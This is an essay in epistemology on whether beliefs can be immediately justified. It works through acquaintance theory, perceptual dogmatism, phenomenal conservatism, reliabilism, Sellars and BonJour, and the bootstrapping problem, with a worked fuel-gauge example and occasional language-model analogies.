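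A defender of strong theory-dependence can reply that a person's justification for believing she has a headache rests on her justification for thinking that people are good judges of their own headaches, which is so common that nobody mentions it. As the fuel gauge example showed, a belief can rest on a premise that does not come to mind. But if the driver had no reason to think that the gauge read "E", she would have no reason to think that the tank was empty, whereas a small child with no evidence about how reliable introspection is still seems justified in believing that his head hurts. The examples therefore support foundationalism, though they do not prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that they leave open whether all other justified beliefs rest on beliefs like these.

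Most of the examples are about the person's own state of mind. Pryor thinks that many beliefs about the world, such as "there is a light ahead", can also be justified without further support. Another example is "there is something wet and noisy ahead", which someone might believe while standing on a beach with her eyes closed. A person asked what justifies her in believing that she has hands would probably say that she can see them, without mentioning how good her eyesight is. Pryor's policy is to accept what seems natural here until an objection forces us to give it up.

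Brogaard and Chudnoff, in *Consciousness and Knowledge*, call philosophers who resist this step "Cartesians". Cartesians think that an experience can immediately justify only beliefs about that experience, and that we have to infer the rest. One traditional reason is the argument from illusion. If someone watches a waterfall for a minute and then looks at the rocks beside it, the rocks appear to drift upwards. Nothing outside her is moving, so, the argument goes, the movement she is aware of must be in her mind. She could not tell this experience from one of real movement, so when she sees real movement she must also be aware only of something in her mind. The most popular reply is to deny that someone who experiences movement must be aware of something that is moving. A novel can describe a moving rock although no rock is moving, and an experience may represent movement in a similar way.

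Even so, people can experience a light when there is no light, whereas it is much harder to see how someone could feel a headache without having one. Whether the beliefs about the light and the headache are justified in the same way depends on what justifies the belief about the headache.

### Direct acquaintance

The headache itself may justify the belief, although facts do not in general justify people in believing them. Rain next week does not justify anyone in believing now that it will rain. The headache is different because the sufferer has a kind of access to it that Bertrand Russell called acquaintance, a direct awareness of something as opposed to a belief about it. Suppose an engrossing conversation takes a man's mind off his toothache. Defenders of acquaintance think that the pain may continue while he is unaware of it, and that the awareness he has lost is more than a belief that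 he is in pain.

Awareness of a fact may not be enough. A person might be aware of a particular shade in her visual field and believe, correctly, that it is fuchsia, although she is bad at naming shades and has made a lucky guess. Richard Fumerton therefore requires three acts of acquaintance. On his account, a person has non-inferential justification for believing P when she has the thought that P and is acquainted with

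1. the fact that P,
2. the thought that P, and
3. the correspondence between the thought and the fact.

The lucky guesser is not aware of the fit between the thought and the fact. This third condition is also meant to escape a dilemma that Laurence BonJour took from Sellars and pressed against foundationalism before he became a foundationalist himself. If awareness already classifies its object, as a belief does, then it seems to need justification. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how it could give a reason for believing one thing rather than another. Fumerton agrees that bare awareness of a fact doesn't justify a belief, but he thinks that awareness of a thought, a fact and their fit can justify one without being a further belief. BonJour's later view is similar.

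This account is demanding, because the subject must be conscious and also aware of her own thoughts and of how they match her experience. The resulting justification is very strong, since nobody can be acquainted with a fact that does not obtain. Fumerton wants to allow for some mistakes, such as taking an itch for a mild pain, so he says that acquaintance with a fact very similar to P can also justify believing P. Several critics, including Michael Huemer, doubt that his account allows this. If there is no pain, the thought "I am in pain" corresponds to no fact, so there is no correspondence for the person to be acquainted with.

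The hardest case for acquaintance is the speckled hen, which Roderick Chisholm discussed in 1942. Someone glances at a hen in good light, and all 48 speckles on the side facing her appear in her visual experience. If she thinks "my experience contains 48 speckles", she is right, and she is directly aware of the experience that makes her right. But she is not justified unless she has counted. If there had been three speckles, a glance would have been enough. So direct awareness of an experience cannot fully explain why a belief about it is justified.

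Fumerton can say that a person who sees three speckles is aware of the fit between her thought and her experience, and that a person who sees 48 is not. This gives the right verdicts. But unless we can tell whether someone is aware of the fit without asking whether her belief seems justified, the theory merely restates the difference it was supposed to explain. Ernest Sosa has suggested a plainer explanation, that people can reliably recognise three speckles at a glance but not 48. If he is right, reliability explains the difference in justification even in the cases that best suited the acquaintance theory.

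Another explanation of the case distinguishes how things seem to a person from the sensations she has. Tucker, in *Seemings and Justification*, argues for this distinction with the example of two people looking at a woman who is married to one of them. Their visual images could be exactly alike, although it seems obvious only to her husband that she is his wife. In the hen case, a person's visual image may likewise contain 48 speckles without its seeming to her that there are 48. On this explanation, the seeming justifies the belief, and the image matters because it helps to produce the seeming.

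Acquaintance also has a very narrow scope. Most of its defenders deny that anyone is acquainted with the past, and the present immediately becomes the past. A quiz contestant may be acquainted with her feeling of confidence that Oslo hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics, but not with the Games themselves. She would have to infer her belief about Oslo from something, and on Fumerton's view she would also need justification for thinking that her premises make it probable.

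### Dogmatism about perception

Pryor's principle covers many more states. To a first approximation, it is that whenever someone has an experience as of p, she thereby has immediate, prima facie justification for believing p. "Prima facie" means that other evidence can defeat the justification, but without such evidence she is simply justified. By "thereby", Pryor means that having the experience is enough, so she doesn't need to notice it and argue from it. He compares her to someone who is justified in believing "p and q", and who is thereby justified in believing p without needing to reflect on the fact that she has a justified belief in "p and q".

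The principle would justify too many beliefs if it covered everything people say they can see. Someone who says she sees a policeman ahead sees that he is one partly by seeing a figure in a blue coat, and she relies on what she knows about uniforms. A friend who "sees" that a student has passed an exam does so by seeing his expression as he comes out. Pryor therefore restricts the official version of his principle to "perceptually basic" propositions, which an experience represents, but not by representing other propositions. He leaves it to psychologists to determine which propositions are basic. An experience might represent a whole hand, or only a flesh-coloured surface of a certain shape. Training could also change which propositions are basic, so that an expert might come to see a painting as expressionist without working it out from the brushwork.

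The justifier is therefore a conscious state with a content. The believer need not be acquainted with her thoughts and their fit to the facts, and the state need not be reliable. Pryor believes, without trying to prove it, that experiences would give this justification however unreliable they were. In *Consciousness and Knowledge*, Brogaard and Chudnoff set out an argument that the way an experience feels is what matters. Suppose a woman looks out of the window, has an experience as of rain, and has no reason to doubt it. She could believe that it is raining, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. Disbelief would be irrational and suspending judgement overcautious, so she should believe it. We seem able to see this without knowing anything about her surroundings or her past record.

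The argument is less convincing for degrees of belief, because there are far more than three options. The experience may make it unreasonable for her to have a credence of 0.2 in rain, but it isn't obvious whether her credence should rise to 0.8 or to 0.99, and dogmatism doesn't settle which. The reference entry *Dogmatism* claims only that experience can confer "at least some degree" of immediate justification, and any account of how much must also answer an objection from probability theory.

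### Seemings of every kind

Huemer's phenomenal conservatism extends dogmatism about perception to all seemings. If a proposition seems true to someone, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it, provided that she has no defeaters. The seeming can come from perception, memory, introspection or intellectual intuition. Dogmatism about perception does not cover the contestant's belief, because she cannot see that Oslo hosted the Games. But it seems to her that Oslo did, roughly as it may seem to someone that he had fish for dinner last night. On phenomenal conservatism, she can therefore have immediate justification for the claim about Oslo, as well as for the claim that she feels confident, without a premise about how often such feelings have been right.

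Huemer's phenomenal conservatism improves on the simpler idea that merely believing something gives a person some justification for it. If a man with no evidence either way somehow came to believe that the number of grains of sand on a beach was even, it would be odd to say that believing this gave him some justification for it. Phenomenal conservatism need not have this implication, since the number does not normally seem even to anyone.

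But this reply works only if seemings are not themselves beliefs, and philosophers disagree about what they are. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and no longer believes that they differ. That is a good reason to distinguish seemings from beliefs. They might instead be inclinations to believe, but Huemer gives three arguments against this:

- Someone may know an illusion so well that she has no inclination to believe it, although it still looks the same.
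- A person may be inclined to believe something because he wants it to be true, although it does not seem true to him.
- How things seem explains what people are inclined to believe. A man is inclined to believe that a bus is coming because it looks to him as if one is, and this would explain nothing if the look just were the inclination.

Huemer and many of his allies conclude that seemings are a special kind of experience that presents its content as true. Critics object that they cannot find any such experience when they introspect. Conee and Tooley suggest that a seeming may be only an inclination to treat some other mental state, such as a visual image of a blue uniform, as evidence.

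Whether seemings are experiences or inclinations to believe affects who can have justification of this kind, though for people the dispute can look like one about labels. A language model that strongly favours "Oslo" over other cities has something resembling an inclination to answer "Oslo", but whether it has experiences is an open question. If seemings are inclinations, a model might have them, but it would then be less clear why they should justify anything. Tucker notes that someone who doubts that a belief can justify its own content will probably also doubt that an inclination to believe that content can justify it.

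Memory raises a further problem, which Tucker also mentions. Most of what people believe is stored in memory and not currently in mind. If seemings are conscious, nothing about Oslo seems true to a person who is asleep or thinking about lunch, but she is still justified in her belief about it. Phenomenal conservatives could reply that an earlier seeming still counts, or that it is enough that Oslo would seem right if she considered the question. Both replies depart from the simple idea that the present seeming alone justifies the belief.

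### The gold prospector and the angry face

The best-known objections to justification by seemings concern where the seemings come from. In a case from Peter Markie (2005), an experienced prospector and a novice look at the same yellow nugget in a pan. The nugget seems to both of them to be gold. The expert has learned to recognise gold on sight, while the nugget seems to the novice to be gold because he badly wants it to be. Phenomenal conservatism appears to imply that they have the same justification for believing it is gold, which is hard to accept.

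In an example from Susanna Siegel, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her belief makes him look angry to her, though his face is neutral. She then takes his face to confirm her belief. If how he looks to her justifies the belief, then an unjustified belief has become justified through an experience that it produced. The same could happen with fear instead of belief.

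Such influence isn't always bad. A child who wants to find Easter eggs may look more closely at patches of colour she would otherwise have ignored, and so notice an egg. The novice's case looks bad because his desire, rather than the nugget's features, explains how the nugget seems to him.

Some philosophers reply that the novice has a defeater, since he must know that he cannot tell gold from fool's gold. But a defeater would show only that he is not justified all things considered, and phenomenal conservatism implies that he has some justification for it to defeat. We can also stipulate that he has never heard of fool's gold. Huemer accepts that the novice is justified if he has no reason to suspect that his desire is influencing him. Others say that he is justified but open to some other criticism, or that his kind of justification could never give him knowledge.

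Jill's case is harder to treat this way, because it contains a kind of double counting. The same difficulty arises even when the original belief is justified. Suppose a woman has good reason to believe that her car is in the garage, and her expectation makes it look to her, at a quick glance, as if the car is there. Phenomenal conservatism implies that her justification has increased. Its defenders compare her to someone who hears from Bill, and then from a second person, that there is free pizza outside. They say the second report gives him more reason to believe it, even if he doesn't know that the second person is only repeating what Bill said.

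When two independent witnesses both said "Oslo", the second report raised the probability of Oslo from 0.2 to 0.36. If the second witness always repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.2. Someone who reasonably believes the witnesses are independent may be blameless in arriving at 0.36, and perhaps that credence is justified given what he knows, but it will be too high on average because the second report adds no information. A defender of phenomenal conservatism has to say that Jill can likewise be justified in becoming more confident, even though her new experience carries no new information about Jack.

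### Reliabilism

Alvin Goldman's reliabilism holds that a belief's justification depends on whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The Stanford entry explains that it is a form of foundationalism because it treats two kinds of process separately. A belief-independent process starts from something other than beliefs, as when light reaching the eye leads someone to believe that there is a table in front of her. Under the principle usually called the base clause, a belief is justified if a reliable belief-independent process produced it and the person has no defeater available. A second clause covers processes that start from beliefs. These must be conditionally reliable, meaning that they usually lead to true beliefs when the starting beliefs are true, and they pass on justification only if the starting beliefs are justified.

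Neither clause requires experience, so a creature that never felt anything but formed accurate beliefs in response to its surroundings would have immediately justified beliefs. Almost any proposition could be immediately justified for someone if a reliable process led to it in the right way. The subject need not know that the process is reliable, which many philosophers find objectionable. Reliability also comes in degrees, which suggests a way to measure the strength of justification. A process that is right 95% of the time seems to justify more confidence than one that is right 70% of the time, although Goldman's original principle is about belief and does not assign credences.

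Reliabilism deals easily with the novice prospector. Wishful thinking is an unreliable way to identify gold, so his belief is unjustified, while the expert's is justified. The theory has more trouble with a case that Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen published in 1983, now known as the new evil demon problem. A demon deceives a woman who, like the brain in a vat, has the experiences, memories and reasoning of an ordinary person but is wrong about nearly everything around her. Her way of forming beliefs about her surroundings is unreliable, so reliabilism implies that those beliefs are unjustified. But she seems to be doing just as well with what she has to go on as her counterpart in the ordinary world.

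Goldman at one point replied that the victim is justified only in a weak sense, because she is not to blame for her beliefs. But someone who reasons according to terrible principles, and cannot detect that they are terrible, may also be blameless. The demon's victim seems to deserve more credit than that, since she attends carefully to her experience and reasons well. Goldman also tried counting a process as reliable if it would be reliable in "normal" worlds, where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. This makes the victim's beliefs justified, but only by making it impossible for those general beliefs to be unjustified, and he soon gave up the proposal. More recent reliabilists have looked for subtler ways to assess the victim's methods by how they perform in worlds other than her own.

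Many opponents of reliabilism take the case to show that justification depends only on the mind. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee hold that if two possible people are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for them to the same extent. Suppose two copies of a language model are in the same internal state when each reports 80% confidence. The first is answering ordinary questions and is right four times out of five when in that state. The second is answering trick questions and is right two times out of five. A reliabilist can say that the first copy's confidence is better justified. If models have mental states, Feldman and Conee's principle implies that both are equally justified, although the second copy's users would have good reason to trust it less.

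### Do rival theories share the problem?

Tucker, who defends dogmatism, admits that he is sometimes inclined to think that a wishful prospector has no justification at all. But in *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too*, Tucker argues that few of dogmatism's critics are in a position to complain. ("Cognitive penetration" is the influence of states such as beliefs and desires on how things appear.)

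He considers two views close to dogmatism. According to entitlement conservatism, perceptual justification has two parts, a seeming and a default entitlement to disregard skeptical hypotheses, such as that one is a brain in a vat. According to experiential coherentism, it consists of experience together with coherence among one's beliefs. Neither view restricts how a seeming can arise. The wishful prospector has the entitlement, since everyone does, and we can suppose that his beliefs cohere. So on both views, his seeming also helps justify his belief that he has found gold.

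Defenders of these views could answer that a wishful seeming is harmless as one part of someone's justification, and that dogmatists go wrong in letting it provide the whole. Tucker compares this to saying that a person with a broken ankle can walk with a crutch. The extra ingredient would have to make up for the particular damage that the desire does. It is hard to see how an entitlement to disregard brains in vats could do that, since it has nothing to do with wishful thinking and would be the same if the nugget looked like gold for good reasons. Coherence might do a little better if the prospector had well-supported beliefs about what gold looks like, but his wishes might also have shaped the beliefs that cohere. Tucker seems to be right about these two views.

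He also thinks that reliabilism fares worse than dogmatism, which is less obvious because reliabilists can easily criticise the novice. But Goldman himself considered a world in which a benevolent demon makes wishful beliefs come true. Wishful thinking would be a reliable process there, so a simple reliabilist has to count the resulting beliefs as justified. The prospector could justifiably believe that the nugget was gold just because he wanted it to be, even if it didn't seem to him to be gold. It is a matter of judgement whether this is worse than what dogmatists accept, since their problem arises in the ordinary world and the reliabilist's arises only in a strange one.

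A problem shared by several theories is still a problem for each of them, and Tucker concedes that little of what he says shows that the objection fails. The objection does not affect views that restrict where seemings can come from, for instance by saying that they justify only if wishes and unjustified beliefs did not produce them. A foundationalist can accept such a condition. Although the prospector's seeming must have an acceptable origin, he does not need justification for believing that it does, so his justification could still be immediate.

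A condition of this kind is compatible with the verdict that the demon's victim is justified, even though her experiences have a bad history too. The victim and her ordinary counterpart are mentally alike, but the two prospectors are not, since the expert has a trained ability to recognise gold and the novice has only a desire that produces the same seeming. So one can consistently hold that justification depends only on the mind, as Feldman and Conee do, while denying that it depends only on how things seem. That combination fits the intuitions about both cases better than phenomenal conservatism or simple reliabilism does, though it still needs an account of which ways of producing a seeming are good and why.

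### Is it self-defeating to reject phenomenal conservatism?

Huemer also has an argument that is supposed to apply to every opponent. In outline, it runs:

1. Apart from beliefs that come from such things as wishful thinking or blind faith, people base their beliefs on how things seem to them.
2. A belief based on something that is not a source of justification is unjustified.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, none of these beliefs is justified.
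4. The belief that phenomenal conservatism is false is one of them.
5. So if phenomenal conservatism is false, nobody is justified in believing that it is.

The argument would not show that phenomenal conservatism is true, any more than the absurdity of radical scepticism shows that some beliefs are justified. But a critic would find it awkward to admit that he had no justification for his criticism.

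The last step wrongly assumes that if phenomenal conservatism is false, seemings never justify beliefs. Phenomenal conservatism is a claim about all seemings, so rejecting it only means holding that some of them, such as the wishful prospector's, do not justify. A critic can base his view on how the prospector's case seems to him, and hold that this seeming justifies because it comes from competent reflection and not from a wish. Huemer can ask how the critic knows that, but he would then be making the sort of demand that foundationalists like him usually reject.

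The second step is also open to doubt, because a state can help to cause a belief without justifying it. Tucker describes simple reliabilists as holding that perceptual seemings are "just along for the ride". On this view, the seeming may be one stage in the process that leads from the table to the belief that there is a table, but the reliability of the process justifies the belief. An acquaintance theorist could similarly say that when a person has a headache, her awareness of the pain both justifies her belief that she has one and makes that belief seem true.

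Huemer's premise is about what a belief is based on, which is more than what causes it. He can therefore reply that nobody accepts a philosophical claim merely as the result of a causal process, and that the critic accepts it for a reason, which is that it seems right. His opponents dispute that this is the critic's reason. A mathematician who has worked through a proof accepts the theorem because of the proof. Each step also seemed valid to her, but if asked for her reason, she would show the steps.

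## Whether a reporter must know that it is reliable

Acquaintance theorists, dogmatists and reliabilists disagree about what gives a belief immediate justification, but none of them thinks the believer must first know how reliable such beliefs are. Wilfrid Sellars thought she must know this, and his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" is the source of most later arguments for this view.

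Anyone who knows that a thermometer is usually accurate can learn the temperature of a room by reading it, but the thermometer itself doesn't know how warm the room is. Sellars considers the proposal that a person's remark "This is green" expresses knowledge if she tends to make it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. As Alston points out, this would be immediate knowledge, because she need not know anything else. But she would have only a reliable response to her surroundings, as the thermometer does. Sellars therefore adds that she must know that such remarks are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions, and must be able to use the fact that she made the remark as a reason for thinking that something green is there.

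An earlier passage of the essay, set in a necktie shop, illustrates how a person might come to know about standard conditions. John, who works in the shop, learned his colour words before it had electric light. After the lights are installed, he shows a friend a tie and calls it green. The friend takes him outside, where he sees that the tie is blue. John first supposes that it was green indoors and has changed, but he comes to accept that moving a tie outdoors doesn't change its colour. From then on, when he sees such a tie under the lamps, he says only that it looks green.

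Sellars concludes that "it looks green" is a cautious remark, in which John says that his experience is like that of seeing that a tie is green, without committing himself to its being green. It does not report a simpler fact from which people work out the colours of things. On his view, John could not make the remark unless he already had the concept of being green and knew something about lighting. Alston (2002), in *Sellars and the "Myth of the Given"*, objects that a fruit can look like a mango to someone who has no concept of a mango. Even if Sellars is right about what John must know in order to think about looks, it doesn't follow that this knowledge is part of what justifies him. Similarly, a child may need to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 before she can think that 2 + 3 = 5, but the first belief does not justify the second.

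The requirement also seems to make it impossible to acquire knowledge by observation. To find out that her colour reports are reliable, a person would have to observe that the things she called green were green. But on Sellars's view, she can't know that by looking until she knows that her reports are reliable. In *Sellars's Two Responses to Skepticism*, Klemick explains how Sellars tried to escape this circle. A child first acquires the habit of saying "green" at the right times, but her reports don't yet express knowledge. Later, when she has enough particular and general beliefs to support one another, they become knowledge together.

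Klemick seems to be right that this answer is coherentist, although Sellars wanted to avoid coherentism. Neither the particular beliefs nor the general ones have any standing until the others support them. As the example of the two witnesses showed, such agreement makes beliefs more probable only given some prior opinion about their sources.

Alston's main complaint is that Sellars hardly argues for the requirement that a reporter know it is reliable. Sellars does observe that making a statement must be connected to its being likely to be true, since otherwise the speaker is right by luck. Alston agrees, but replies that a reliable habit of saying "green" only when something green is there already provides the connection. The point about luck doesn't show that the speaker must also know about the habit.

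### The dilemma about content

The dilemma that Fumerton's account is meant to escape also goes back to Sellars, but it is not about reliability. BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, uses it against the traditional view that people directly apprehend, or "intuit", some facts. An intuition seems to need justification itself if it represents something as being the case, as a belief does, but it seems unable to provide any justification if it does not.

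Foundationalists might say that intuitions are enough like beliefs to justify other beliefs, but different enough not to need justification themselves. BonJour objects that we could end any regress this way. For example, someone puzzled by an endless series of causes could postulate "semi-events", which cause other events but need no causes themselves. BonJour also thinks that a state can justify beliefs because it represents something as true, and that it needs justification for the same reason, so no state could justify beliefs without needing justification itself.

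Pryor denies this in *There Is Immediate Justification*, arguing that an experience can represent the world as being a certain way without being a state that a person can be justified or unjustified in having. If someone knows that two lines are equal, she is not unreasonable if one still looks longer to her, but she would be unreasonable to believe that it is longer. If Pryor is right, beliefs need justification because they are beliefs, not because they have content, so the foundationalist has a principled reason for treating experiences differently. The example of the angry face puts some pressure on this reply, because Jill's experience of Jack seems to inherit a fault from the unjustified belief that produced it.

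Pryor also questions whether a state must have content to justify a belief. A headache may not represent anything as being the case, but it is hard to see why it could not justify someone in believing that she has a headache. We still need to explain why it would justify that belief and not some other. As the speckled hen case showed, it can't be enough that the belief is true and about the headache, and Fumerton would add that she must be aware of the fit between her thought and the pain. In a different kind of example, from Alston, a man with his eyes shut wonders whether there are squirrels in his front yard, then opens his eyes and is aware of the squirrels themselves. Alston thinks this awareness involves more than applying concepts to the squirrels, and it can be a basis for beliefs about them.

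So the dilemma does not refute immediate justification by experience, but it is harder to answer for confidence. If a quiz contestant has a feeling of assurance with no content, it does not favour Oslo over Helsinki. If she is confident *that Oslo hosted the Games*, her state does favour Oslo, but it looks very much like a belief, and we can ask whether she is justified in having it. Pryor's reply would help her only if she also had something more like an experience in which Oslo seemed right.

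### BonJour's argument and Norman the clairvoyant

BonJour's 1978 paper also contains a more careful argument for something like Sellars's requirement. He uses "basic" for beliefs that have immediate justification, and he restricts the argument to empirical beliefs, so it doesn't apply to simple arithmetic. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. If a belief is basic, some feature of it, F, makes it so.
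2. Justification aims at truth, so F must make the belief likely to be true.
3. F justifies a person in holding the belief only if she is justified in believing that the belief has F and that beliefs with F are likely to be true.
4. She cannot be justified in believing both of these things without relying on experience.
5. So her justification depends on at least one other empirical belief, and the original belief was not basic after all.

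BonJour supports the fourth step by pointing out that if both claims could be known by reflection alone, so could the empirical belief that follows from them. In a footnote, he imagines a person whose reliable beliefs are also spontaneous and highly compelling, and who notices how often such beliefs turn out true. She would then have a good argument for trusting the next such belief, but that belief would no longer be basic. The same is true of a contestant who trusts her confidence because of her past record.

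The argument depends on its third step, which BonJour defends by saying that justification is a matter of responsibility. In his view, someone who accepts a belief without a reason to think it true is neglecting the pursuit of truth, even if she is reliable. He is responding to David Armstrong, who compared a person with non-inferential knowledge to a thermometer because a law of nature connects her belief with the fact she believes. BonJour replies that such a person would be a useful instrument for somebody who knew about the law, but would have no reason of her own to think her belief was true.

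Laurence BonJour's best-known example comes from his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Norman is a highly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or that he has it. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. He has no other evidence about where the President is. His belief seems unjustified, although a reliable process produced it. A friend who had secretly kept a record of Norman's beliefs about the President would be justified in relying on him, but Norman hasn't seen the record.

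According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman answered that Norman does have a defeater, presumably because he should be suspicious of a belief that comes from nowhere. But we can change the details so that he has no grounds for suspicion. Alston later suggested that a justified belief must come from a reliable experience that the believer is aware of, even if she doesn't know that it is reliable. Jack Lyons replies that an unusual itch might accompany Norman's clairvoyant beliefs and be an excellent sign that they are true, but it would not seem to help him if he didn't know what it meant.

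Lyons also describes an alien whose whole species has evolved organs for clairvoyance. He thinks the alien's clairvoyant beliefs are justified even if it knows nothing about these organs or how reliable they are. If he is right, Norman's ignorance of his own reliability is not enough to explain what is wrong with his belief. Small children's beliefs about what they see support the same conclusion. Norman's case is therefore good evidence that reliability is not enough for justification, but much weaker evidence for the third step of BonJour's argument.

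The case is also awkward for phenomenal conservatives, who hold that when something seems true to someone, that gives them some justification for believing it. If it suddenly seems to Norman that the President is in New York, they must say he has some justification for believing so. They can add that he soon loses most of this justification, because an ordinary adult knows people can't normally tell such things from a distance.

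Whether Norman knows his record matters more when we ask how confident he should be. Suppose nine in ten of his clairvoyant beliefs are true. His friend, who knows this, has good reason to be 90% confident that the President is in New York. Even if Norman is justified in believing it, nothing he is aware of favours 90% confidence over 60% or 99%.

### Being justified and showing that one is

Alston accepts that a justifying feature must make a belief likely to be true. But he rejects the third step, and suspects that Sellars and BonJour confuse being justified with the activity of justifying. Only the activity requires a person to give reasons, including any for thinking that her belief is of a reliable kind. For example, Alston often takes himself to know that his wife is upset, though he would struggle to say how he can tell.

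BonJour doesn't require people to rehearse an argument, but he says they must have one available if someone questions the belief. Alston sees no reason to accept even this, and he thinks the appeal to responsibility fails too. People can usually be responsible only for what they can control, and they don't choose most of their beliefs. For example, someone who sees a truck coming down the street would not know how to stop believing that it is there.

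Even if people did have duties about what to believe, BonJour would need a strong rule, such as that a person may trust his eyes only if he has reason to think the light is normal. A rule against trusting our eyes in abnormal light would be too weak, because a man who trusts his eyes in normal light complies with it whether or not he has any evidence about the light. Alston finds no argument for the stronger rule, and points out that infants and dogs, who can't follow either rule, learn a lot about their surroundings by perception.

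These replies show that BonJour has not established the third step. They don't explain why Norman's belief seems bad, because it seems bad even if nobody asks him to defend it. An opponent of Alston can drop the talk of responsibility and rely on the example alone. But the opponent then has to explain why Norman needs evidence of his own reliability when an infant does not.

Another difficulty eventually mattered to BonJour himself. If the third step is correct, it also applies to coherentism, the view he held at the time. Let F be the feature of fitting well with the rest of one's beliefs. A person would then need to be justified in believing that her beliefs fit together and that beliefs which fit together are likely to be true. The same demand applies to those two beliefs, and so on without end. As the Stanford entry notes, the argument is equally damaging to every theory of justification.

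BonJour later became a foundationalist and, like Fumerton, appealed to direct awareness of the fit between a belief and an experience. He still thought that something must support the belief from the believer's own point of view, but no longer thought that it had to be a justified belief about reliability. The epistemologist Michael Bergmann doubts that this compromise is stable. If being aware of the fit includes believing that the fit obtains, the regress starts again. If it does not, Bergmann thinks that the truth of the belief may be as much of an accident from the believer's point of view as it was from Norman's. A foundationalist can answer that a person who is directly aware of the fit has the assurance that Norman lacks. But this answer works only for beliefs about what she is directly aware of, which excludes beliefs about the President or the Winter Olympics.

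### Easy knowledge

If people don't need to know that a source is reliable before they learn from it, they seem able to find out that it is reliable much too easily. The philosopher Stewart Cohen drew attention to this problem in 2002. One of his examples is about a shopper who wants a red table and worries about buying a white table under red lights. She looks at a table, and it looks red. She might now reason:

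1. This table is red.
2. If it is red, it is not a white table lit by red lights.
3. So it is not a white table lit by red lights.

If the look of a table immediately justifies someone in believing that it is red, she also seems justified in believing that it is not a white table under red lights, since this obviously follows. But a white table under red lights would have looked the same, so it is hard to believe that she could rule out that possibility by looking at the table. Roger White later turned this objection into a formal argument about probabilities. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick would say that someone can know the premises of such an argument without being able to know its conclusion. Most philosophers reject this view because people constantly gain knowledge by deduction.

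In Jonathan Vogel's version, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge indicates, although she has no information about whether it works. If the gauge is in fact reliable, a simple reliabilist will say that her beliefs about the tank are justified. Each time she looks at the gauge, she believes that the tank is at a certain level, sees that the gauge reads that level, and concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable. This way of reasoning is called bootstrapping. Every step seems permissible if her beliefs about the tank are justified, but she has done nothing to test the gauge.

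In the following example, she looks at the gauge on ten occasions, and a mechanic separately measures the fuel with a dipstick.

| Occasion | Gauge reads | Roxanne believes | Her score | Dipstick shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | full | right | full |
| 2 | three-quarters | three-quarters | right | half |
| 3 | half | half | right | half |
| 4 | quarter | quarter | right | half |
| 5 | full | full | right | full |
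| 6 | three-quarters | three-quarters | right | three-quarters |
| 7 | half | half | right | quarter |
| 8 | half | half | right | quarter |
| 9 | full | full | right | three-quarters |
| 10 | quarter | quarter | right | quarter |

Roxanne gives the gauge ten out of ten, and the mechanic gives it five. Roxanne would have given it ten whatever was in the tank, because she copied her beliefs about the fuel from the gauge.

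Suppose Roxanne starts by thinking her gauge is equally likely to be good, with a 0.9 chance of being right on each reading, or poor, with a 0.5 chance, and that the readings are independent. If the dipstick had agreed with all ten readings, the probability that the gauge is good would have risen from 0.5 to about 0.997, because ten agreements have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, with a good gauge and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, with a poor one. The dipstick actually agreed with five readings and disagreed with five, which lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.006. Roxanne's own perfect score was certain with either gauge, so it leaves the probability at 0.5. Similarly, a language model marked against its own answers would get full marks even if it had invented them all.

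In this example the gauge is poor, so a reliabilist need not say that Roxanne's beliefs were justified. But her score would have been the same with an excellent gauge, and would have been no better evidence. Pryor's dogmatism does not imply that she was justified in either case, since he thinks beliefs based on gauges are inferential. For a dogmatist, the parallel case is someone who looks at ten coloured cards, believes that each has the colour it appears to have, and concludes that her colour vision is excellent.

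### Replies to the bootstrapping problem

Pryor, Peter Markie and Bergmann suggest that such reasoning is useless against someone who doubts the source but may still justify someone who doesn't. Cohen and Vogel find this hard to accept, and the calculation supports them. Roxanne started with an even chance that the gauge was poor and had no particular suspicion of it, yet her score gave her no evidence about whether it was reliable.

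Other foundationalists reply that every view has the problem. Even someone who accepts immediate justification only for beliefs like "this is a pain" can argue that if it is a pain, it is not an itch that she has mistaken for one. She can also note that she is directly aware of one fact after another, and conclude that direct awareness is a good source of true beliefs. Fumerton answers that these arguments seem much less objectionable than Roxanne's. If they are, it is presumably because we already regard direct awareness of pain as an excellent source of true beliefs, and that leaves unexplained where our justification for regarding it that way comes from.

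Crispin Wright (2012), in *Replies Part IV*, thinks that Roxanne goes wrong on the first occasion, before she has any record to generalise from. One of his examples is a man who asks Smith the time. Smith looks at his watch and says that it is eight o'clock. The man concludes that it is eight o'clock, and then that Smith told the truth. This argument doesn't justify the man in believing that Smith told the truth, because he was already relying on Smith's truthfulness when he accepted that it was eight o'clock. In Wright's terms, the argument does not "transmit" justification to its conclusion, even if the man has justification available for the conclusion whenever he is justified in believing the premises.

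Wright generalises the point to any method of finding something out. Suppose a man measures the sides of a water tank with a tape to work out its capacity. His result is reliable only if the tape keeps its length, the sides are regular and his hand is steady. He may discover a problem while measuring, for instance if he gets different lengths for the same edge. Roxanne could likewise discover that her gauge was faulty if the needle jumped about while the car was parked. If the man gets the same length each time, he has some reason to think that the tape is stable, but only if the edge is stable too. He can check some of his assumptions by relying on others, but measuring the tank can't give him more confidence that everything the method depends on is in order.

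This explains what is wrong with bootstrapping, but it leaves the foundationalist with a difficult choice. If Roxanne, or the woman with the coloured cards, is justified in believing that her source was right on a given occasion, but not by her reasoning, then her justification must have come from somewhere else. If she needed it before she could learn anything from the source, strong theory-dependence is correct about her case. If the foundationalist says instead that she had it without needing it, he must explain where it came from.

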